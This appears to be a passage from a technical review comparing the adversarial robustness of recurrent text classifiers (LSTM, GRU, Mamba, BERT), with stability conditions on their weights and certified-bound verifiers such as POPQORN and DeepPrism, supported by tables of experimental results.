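| Data | Removed: CNN | Removed: LSTM | Removed: BERT | Added: CNN | Added: LSTM | Added: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 2.7 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 16.4 | 12.4 | −2.7 |
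| TREC-6 questions | 40.0 | 16.8 | 48.1 | 10.8 | 16.1 | 30.4 |
| Tweets | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.8 | −0.2 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| BBC News | 1.9 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 23.9 | −0.3 |

Miyajiwala and colleagues conclude that LSTMs are slightly more sensitive than CNNs, but in these settings the difference depends on how the text is changed. When stop words were removed, the LSTM lost much less accuracy than the CNN on the question dataset and about the same on the others. BERT, which Hsieh and colleagues found hardest to fool, lost the most on every dataset. The losses on questions were large partly because the task is to identify what kind of answer a question needs, and stop words usually include "who" and "where".

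The LSTM's worst result was a loss of 23.9 points on BBC News, where unknown-word entries made up almost half of the test text. When the same words had their own vocabulary entries, it lost only 2.6 points, so most of the loss came from the unfamiliar embedding and little from having to carry its state past so many extra words.

These tests measure average sensitivity, which can be low even in a network that fails badly under attack. For example, Behjati and colleagues' LSTM withstood random insertions much better than adversarially chosen ones.

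### Newer gated recurrences

Some recent language models have returned to recurrence. The best-known design is Mamba, a state-space model, which updates a state at every word but uses a simpler rule than an LSTM. For one coordinate of the input, a Mamba layer computes

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A} \odot h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The entries of $A$ are negative and $\Delta_t$ is positive, so the factor on the old state lies between 0 and 1, like a forget gate. A large $\Delta_t$ clears the old state and writes more of the current input. The layer computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current input alone, whereas an LSTM's gates also depend on the previous hidden state. The layer therefore lacks the indirect paths through recurrent weights, and a disturbance already in the state can't grow within the layer. An attacker can still alter the current word to change what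 the layer writes, erases and reads out, and a full model stacks many such layers.

The available tests give conflicting results about how robust the result is. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) applies the fast gradient sign method to a Mamba model and a transformer on financial data. Without perturbation, their mean squared errors were almost equal, at 0.00184 and 0.00183. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, Mamba's error rose to 17 times its unperturbed value, while the transformer's less than doubled. The researchers decline to rank the models on this basis because neither could usefully predict returns.

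The result was the opposite for images. The survey *Mamba in Vision* (2024) reports that VMamba resists attacks better than transformers do, especially at small sizes. It identifies the parameters $B$ and $C$ as the weak points and reports that the parameter $\Delta$ gives some protection against white-box attacks.

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) tests adversarial prompts on Mamba-2.8b and on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data. Unlike earlier comparisons, this design rules out pre-training data as an explanation for any difference between the models. However, both models generate text, and none of these three experiments measures how a Mamba text classifier responds to perturbed embeddings.

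### Differences between the networks besides recurrence

The LSTM classifiers in these comparisons use their hidden states differently. Li and colleagues used the last state, Hsieh and colleagues an attention layer, and Miyajiwala and colleagues max pooling. This choice can matter as much as the architecture. In Behjati and colleagues' tests, inserting a single word did far more damage to an LSTM that used the last state than to one that used mean pooling.

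Differences in accuracy also complicate the comparisons. Hsieh and colleagues attacked only reviews that every model had classified correctly, which stops ordinary mistakes from counting as successful attacks. The models' margins on those reviews can still differ, and a review that a model barely gets right needs only a small perturbation to be misclassified. Li and colleagues counted every text that ended up in the chosen class as a success, including any that the network would have put there without the trigger.

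The comparison of BERT with and without pre-training is also confounded, because Hsieh and colleagues gave the version without pre-training only three layers, while BERT has many more. Similar success rates under the greedy attack could mean that pre-training has no effect, or that the effects of pre-training and depth cancelled out.

A larger vocabulary also gives an attacker more words to try, and so a better chance of finding a harmful one. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the networks without BERT's vectors had a vocabulary of 746,663 words on Yelp and 17,356 on SST-2. BERT builds its input from a fixed list of roughly 30,000 words and pieces of words, and the attack used only the whole words. Part of BERT's apparent strength on Yelp may therefore come from its shorter list.

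The largest problem is that a success rate depends on the attack as well as the network. Li and colleagues also devised attacks that need only one example text and average its gradients over ten altered copies. On Yelp, with the networks' own embeddings, one of these attacks fooled the LSTM 100% of the time and the CNN and the self-attention network 0% of the time. The standard attack had fooled the LSTM 55% of the time, the CNN 100% and the self-attention network 15%. Someone who ran only the new attack would have concluded that only the LSTM was vulnerable.

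An attack can also make a network look more robust than other models if the attack's words were chosen using one of those models. *Crafting Adversarial Attacks on Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Anderson, Bartolo and Tandon, compared an LSTM with two simpler classifiers of film reviews, naive Bayes and a linear support vector machine, which consider which words occur but ignore their order. Swapping the five most telling words in each review lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 82.24% to 59.36%, and both simpler classifiers did worse. But the attack took its words from the naive Bayes model, so it suited that model best. When Anderson and colleagues used the LSTM's own gradients to replace up to 35 words, its accuracy fell to 39.86%. They did not run an equivalent attack on the other two classifiers.

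Running several attacks on each network and keeping the worst result would reduce this problem, but a stronger attack might still exist. Certified bounds avoid the problem by proving that no perturbation below a given size can change the prediction. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) computes these bounds for vanilla RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs.

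## Stability conditions and certified bounds on the output

A certified bound usually applies to only one text, but control engineers have derived conditions on a network's weights that limit the effect of a disturbance for every possible input.

### Incremental stability

Engineers use recurrent networks to predict how physical systems such as water tanks and ovens will behave. A brief sensor fault should not corrupt the predictions for long, so they look for a property called incremental input-to-state stability. Suppose two copies of a network have the same weights but different starting states, $h_0$ and $h'_0$, and different inputs. The network has the property if every such pair satisfies

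$$\lVert h_t - h'_t \rVert_\infty \le \beta\big(\lVert h_0 - h'_0 \rVert_\infty,\, t\big) + \gamma\big(\max_{s} \lVert x_s - x'_s \rVert_\infty\big)$$

The function $\beta$ falls to zero as $t$ grows, so the effect of different starting states fades. The function $\gamma$ is zero when the inputs are identical and increases with the largest difference between them, so close inputs give close states.

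How close the states are depends on how steep $\gamma$ is. Take a simplified unit with $h_t = a h_{t-1} + x_t$ and an attacker who shifts every input by 0.01. The state shifts by at most $0.01/(1-a)$, which is 0.05 for $a = 0.8$ and 0.5 for $a = 0.98$. Both units are incrementally stable, but the shift can be ten times as large in the one with the longer memory. An incrementally stable network can therefore still be vulnerable to small input perturbations.

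### A condition on the weights of a GRU

Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, derived a condition that guarantees incremental stability for a GRU. Let $\lVert U \rVert_\infty$ be the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of $U$. The condition is

$$\lVert U_h \rVert_\infty \left( \tfrac14 \lVert U_r \rVert_\infty + \bar r \right) < 1 - \frac{1 + \bar h}{4(1 - \bar z)}\, \lVert U_z \rVert_\infty$$

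Here $\bar r$, $\bar z$ and $\bar h$ are upper limits on the reset gate, the update gate and the candidate. They assume that every input coordinate and state entry lies between −1 and 1 and has the worst possible sign. The left side limits how much of a difference in the old state passes through the candidate, and the fraction on the right does the same for the update gate. If the inequality holds, each step multiplies the largest difference between two states by less than 1.

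The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It can reject stable networks, partly because it combines worst cases that cannot occur together. The factor of 1/4 is the slope of $\sigma$ when a gate is at 0.5, but the same fraction contains $1 - \bar z$, which is smallest when the gate is near 1. At a gate value of 0.98, the slope is only 0.0196, about 13 times smaller than the condition assumes.

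The row sums also grow with the size of the network. Suppose each unit's update gate has 128 weights on the embedding and 128 on the old state, with an average absolute value of 0.05. Their absolute values add up to 12.8, so $\bar z$ is within 0.000003 of 1 and the right side of the inequality is about −1.2 million. The condition fails even though a real review would rarely bring the gate near that value, since positive and negative contributions would largely cancel.

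### Recovery after a disturbance

Incremental stability implies that a network eventually recovers from a temporary disturbance, but it doesn't determine how soon. Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) address this for LSTMs in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*. They define recovery time as the number of steps after the inputs return to normal until the output comes within a chosen distance of its undisturbed value and stays there.

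Their guarantee uses a 2 × 2 matrix that limits how differences in the cell state and the hidden state pass to the next step. For a one-layer LSTM it is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} \bar f & \alpha \\ \bar o \bar f & \;\bar o \alpha + \tfrac14 \tanh(\bar c) \lVert U_o \rVert_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac14 \bar c\, \lVert U_f \rVert_2 + \tfrac14 \bar g\, \lVert U_i \rVert_2 + \bar i\, \lVert U_c \rVert_2$$

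The bars again mark upper limits, and $\bar g$ is the limit for the candidate. The three terms of $\alpha$ are worst-case versions of the routes through the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate. If the spectral radius of $A$ is below 1, the LSTM is incrementally stable, and differences between two runs with the same inputs eventually shrink at least as fast as powers of that radius. Ignoring a correction factor, a difference falls to a hundredth of its size in 44 steps with a radius of 0.9, and in 228 steps with a radius of 0.98.

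The resulting limit on recovery time depends only on the weights, so it holds however large the disturbance was, provided the inputs stayed within their allowed range. It can still be far above the true recovery time. Yoshihara and colleagues tighten the limit by using the bound on the hidden state to recompute the bounds on the gates, which then gives a smaller bound on the hidden state. In 20 LSTMs with random weights, 20 rounds of this lowered the spectral radius by 32% on average and brought all the networks within the guarantee. The improvement was much smaller for LSTMs trained to predict the water level in a system of two tanks.

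Engineers can also add a training penalty to reduce the spectral radius. In the two-tank system, lowering the target from 0.9 to 0.5 shortened the recovery time but increased the prediction error.

A stability condition does not always reduce accuracy. De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, trained LSTMs to satisfy $\bar f + \bar i\, \lVert U_c \rVert_\infty < 1$. This condition resembles the one Can and colleagues derived for an LSTM at rest, but it uses worst-case gate values and omits the output gate. It ensures a weaker property, that the states stay within limits set by the inputs and biases once the effect of the starting state has faded. On data from an oven that shrinks plastic film around packs of bottles, the resulting LSTM outperformed LSTMs and GRUs trained without such a condition. An oven's temperature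 probably depends little on the distant past, so a model can forget old inputs without losing much accuracy.

### Can a model that remembers early words be stable?

A stability guarantee limits the effect of any change to the input, whether it comes from an attacker or reflects a real difference in meaning. If an LSTM recovers from any disturbance within 20 words and its classifier uses only the last state, a "not" more than 20 words from the end can have little effect on the output.

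Some kinds of memory are incompatible with incremental stability. A network that stores a yes-or-no answer indefinitely has at least two states that persist when it receives the same neutral words. Two copies of the network, one started in each state, never converge, so the network is not incrementally stable.

A network can meet the definition and still carry a difference through a whole text, because real texts are finite. In the task that Fan and colleagues used, the network had to compare the first and last of 100 symbols. If it kept 98% of a difference at each step, about 14% would remain after 99 steps, which could be enough for the classifier to use. The Yelp LSTM that Maheswaranathan and colleagues examined had a mode that decayed by only about 0.1% per word. A disturbance along that mode would take about 4,600 words to shrink to a hundredth of its size, far more than a review contains.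 A proof that the network eventually recovers would therefore not protect its users in practice.

The conditions on the weights are much stricter than the definition. If a GRU's update gate can reach 0.98 and its candidate can come close to 1, the condition of Bonassi and colleagues requires every row of $U_z$ to sum to less than 0.04. The update gate could then hardly respond to the old state. For the LSTM, the spectral radius of $A$ is at least $\bar f$, so a forget gate that can reach 0.98 limits the guaranteed rate of recovery, whatever the other weights are. Yoshihara and colleagues expect accuracy to fall more, and estimates of recovery time to be worse, in tasks that need long memory.

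With mean pooling, a network can forget quickly and still count evidence from the whole review, because each hidden state has a direct path to the output. But an attacker can use the same paths, so fast recovery of the hidden state no longer protects the output. A text classifier that depends on early words can be formally stable, but it probably cannot have both a short guaranteed recovery time and good accuracy.

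### How POPQORN certifies a prediction

Ko and colleagues avoid this conflict by making a narrower claim. POPQORN does not require the network to forget anything. For one network and one input sequence, it computes a budget $\epsilon$ such that the label stays the same if every embedding moves by at most $\epsilon$. For a vanilla RNN, it works as follows:

1. Choose a trial value of $\epsilon$ and work out the range that each pre-activation can take at each word.
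2. Draw two straight lines for each unit, one that stays above the $\tanh$ over the whole range and one that stays below it.
3. Start from a class score, which is a weighted sum of the entries of $h_n$. To get an upper limit on the score, replace each entry by its upper line if its weight is positive and by its lower line if the weight is negative.
4. The limit is now a linear function of $h_{n-1}$ and $x_n$. Repeat the replacement for $h_{n-1}$, and continue back to the first word.
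5. Find the largest value of the resulting linear function within the budget. Compute a lower limit on the score in the same way, with the lines exchanged.
6. If the lower limit for the predicted class exceeds the upper limits for all the others, the prediction is certified at this $\epsilon$. Try a larger value, or a smaller one if the test fails, until the search converges.

The ranges in step 1 come from the same procedure, applied to earlier words. In step 5, the upper limit has the form

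$$\text{constant} + \sum_t \Lambda_t W x_t + \epsilon \sum_t \lVert \Lambda_t W \rVert_q$$

where $x_t$ are the original embeddings, $\Lambda_t$ is a row of combined weights and slopes, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_q$ is the dual norm. An attacker's first-order estimate also multiplies the budget by a dual norm. The difference is that the attacker uses slopes at a single point, which can be wrong elsewhere, while POPQORN uses lines that hold over the entire range.

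### Why a gate loosens the bounds

Each gate in an LSTM multiplies a quantity that also depends on the input, so a line is not enough to bound the product. POPQORN uses gradient descent to find two planes that bound each product from above and below.

To see what this costs, take the product $\sigma(v)\,c$, where $v$ is a forget gate's pre-activation and $c$ is a cell entry, and let both vary from −1 to 1. The gate then varies from 0.27 to 0.73. The planes

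$$0.5\,c + 0.2311 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.5\,c - 0.2311$$

enclose the product. At the centre, where $v$ and $c$ are both 0, the product is exactly 0 but the planes are 0.46 apart. No other planes can do better there. An upper plane has to reach 0.731 where both variables are 1 and −0.269 where both are −1, and its height at the centre is the average of its heights at these two corners, which is at least 0.231. The lower plane has the same problem at the other two corners.

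For comparison, the best lines around $\tanh$ over the same range are about 0.11 apart at the centre. If the gate were constant, the product would be a straight line with no gap. The gap also grows with the range of the cell state, and the planes are 1.85 apart if $c$ can vary from −4 to 4. The extra width enlarges the range of the new cell state, which enters another product at the next word.

### Certified bounds and successful attacks

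Ko and colleagues tested vanilla RNNs and LSTMs that read images of handwritten digits in 4, 7 or 14 pieces. The table shows average L2 perturbations per piece for networks with 32 hidden units. The estimate comes from CLEVER-RNN, which divides the margin by the sum of the estimated largest gradients near the input and is not a guaranteed bound. The attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

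| Pieces | Network | Certified bound | Uncertified estimate | Attack | Attack divided by certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Vanilla RNN | 0.203 | 0.886 | 1.377 | 6.8 |
| 4 | LSTM | 0.232 | 0.830 | 1.332 | 5.7 |
| 7 | Vanilla RNN | 0.105 | 0.685 | 1.030 | 9.9 |
| 7 | LSTM | 0.140 | 0.729 | 1.073 | 7.7 |
| 14 | Vanilla RNN | 0.049 | 0.507 | 0.758 | 15 |
| 14 | LSTM | 0.059 | 0.669 | 0.909 | 15 |

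The smallest harmful perturbation is between the certified bound and the attack's perturbation in size. Going from 4 to 14 pieces reduces the vanilla RNN's certified bound to about a quarter, while the attack's perturbation shrinks by almost half. This suggests that much of the drop in the bound comes from errors that build up over the steps, although the pieces also get smaller.

The gate products complicated the calculation, but they did not leave the LSTMs with a wider relative gap than the vanilla RNNs, and the LSTMs' certified bounds were slightly higher at this size. With 128 hidden units and 4 pieces, the vanilla RNN has the higher bound, at 0.282 compared with 0.249 for the LSTM. Either network could still be the more robust one, because the smallest harmful perturbation lies on average between 0.249 and 1.94 for the LSTM and between 0.282 and 2.17 for the vanilla RNN.

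A certified bound depends on both the network and the verification method. As an extreme example, a network could compute the gate product above twice and subtract one copy from the other. Its output would always be 0, so no attack could change it. A verifier that bounds each copy separately would still allow outputs from −0.46 to 0.46 at the centre.

The uncertified estimates are much closer to the perturbation sizes at which the attack succeeds, but they can overstate robustness. For a vanilla RNN with 64 hidden units and 14 pieces, the average L1 estimate was 2.60, while the attack succeeded with an average of 2.11, so the estimate must have been too high for at least some digits.

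#### Bounds for single words

POPQORN can also fix all but one of the embeddings and certify how far the remaining one may move. Ko and colleagues did this for an LSTM that classifies questions by the kind of answer they need. The three words with the smallest certified bounds included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in a question about a location. A person would expect these words to matter, but a small bound can reflect loose planes at that position as well as real sensitivity.

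A related test used digits recorded as pen strokes, where each input gives the pen's movement from the previous point. Later points generally had larger certified bounds than earlier ones. Ko and colleagues explain that moving an early point shifts everything drawn after it, so an early change alters the shape more. In their example, the starting point was an exception and had a fairly large bound.

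#### Cost

Certifying 1,000 inputs for LSTMs on a server with 16 graphics processors took about four hours with 4 pieces and a day with 14, or about 4 and 23 minutes of processor time per input, respectively. A gradient attack needs one backward pass per step.

### Tighter planes around the gates

Later verifiers reduce the looseness that the planes introduce. Prover (2021) chose the upper and lower planes separately, keeping each close to the product at a set of sampled points. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepPrism, which chooses both planes together. It minimises a weighted sum of the gap at the centre, which determines the volume between the planes, and the planes' steepness, which affects the surface area.

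In the example above, volume alone does not determine which upper plane to choose. The plane $0.19\,v + 0.31\,c + 0.2311$ is also valid and has the same height at the centre as $0.5\,c + 0.2311$. DeepPrism's second criterion favours the less steep plane, which is the one that includes $v$.

DeepPrism can also divide the range of the two variables into smaller rectangles, find planes for each, and search for the combination that best certifies the prediction. The table gives the percentage of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews that each method certified for an LSTM with GloVe embeddings.

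| L-infinity budget | Prover, one pair of planes | DeepPrism, one pair of planes | DeepPrism, 16 rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77 | 84 | 95 |
| 0.07 | 48 | 59 | 88 |
| 0.09 | 27 | 28 | 69 |
| 0.11 | 11 | 16 | 54 |
| 0.13 | 10 | 12 | 28 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Most of the improvement came from dividing the range, which increased the running time about tenfold. Lin and colleagues found that the choice of planes made little difference once both systems used several. With one pair of planes, DeepPrism's advantage over Prover was larger on digits. At a budget of 0.012, DeepPrism certified 83 of 100 digits that an LSTM read in 4 pieces, compared with 45 for Prover. With 7 pieces, DeepPrism certified 53 and Prover 14. On two sets of speech recordings, the gains were at most three percentage points.

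Verifiers can now certify real reviews, but only against small changes to the embeddings. A budget of 0.11 covers a replacement word only if its embedding differs from the original word's by at most 0.11 in every coordinate. The attack by Gong and colleagues, which also used GloVe vectors, needed steps of about 0.40 per coordinate before most of its effect on film reviews survived rounding to real words. The two studies may have scaled the vectors differently, but these certificates probably cover few word substitutions.

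### Splitting a range into cases

Splitting the problem into cases can also tighten a failed certificate. In the gate example, if we treat $v$ below 0 and $v$ above 0 separately, the gate varies by half as much in each case, and the gap at the centre of each falls from 0.46 to 0.23. If the prediction is safe in both cases, it is safe overall.

Each split can double the number of cases, so the difficulty is choosing what to split. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, start with POPQORN's bounds and split only after those bounds fail. They consider units whose pre-activation can be positive or negative, use gradients to estimate how much each contributes to the score, and keep the top five. They split the earliest of these first, because a tighter range at an early step also tightens the ranges at all later steps. For LSTMs,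 they split at the point that leaves the least area between the bounding lines, and this point need not be zero.

The method was tested on 50 inputs per network. For each input, the L2 budget increased from 0.005 in steps of 0.001 until the plain bounds failed, and splitting was then tried at that same budget. For a vanilla RNN with 16 $\tanh$ units and pen strokes as input, the plain bounds eventually failed on every input. Splitting certified 30 of the 50 inputs for sequences of 30 steps and 16 of the 50 for sequences of 45 steps. With 128 units, it certified 3 and 1, respectively.

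LSTMs became difficult much sooner. For one with 32 hidden units, splitting recovered 14 of 16 failures when the network read each digit in one step, 23 of 34 in two steps, 18 of 50 in four and 8 of 50 in seven. Lin and Hong attribute the decline to the additional gates at each step, because each split then removes a smaller share of the total error.

A recovered certificate may also be a very small gain. The test shows that splitting succeeds at the first budget where the plain bounds fail, which can be just 0.001 above the last budget they certified, but not how much further the budget could rise. A prediction that remains uncertified after all the splits may still be robust.

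### The distance to ordinary text classifiers

An LSTM with 128 units that reads a 71-word review, the average length in Papernot and colleagues' experiment, has 36,352 pre-activations in its gates and candidates. Five splits can remove only a tiny part of their total error. The digit LSTMs in these tests read at most 14 pieces, and Lin and Hong's splitting experiments stopped at 7. DeepPrism's review results are the most relevant to text, but they come from short snippets and small budgets, whereas the average IMDB review that Miyato and colleagues used has 239 words.

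Certification is less developed for GRUs than for LSTMs. Ko and colleagues derived bounds for GRUs, but their main comparison with attacks covers only vanilla RNNs and LSTMs. DeepPrism's experiments use LSTMs, and Lin and Hong leave GRUs to future work. The certified results therefore cannot show whether a GRU is more or less robust than an LSTM on the same text.
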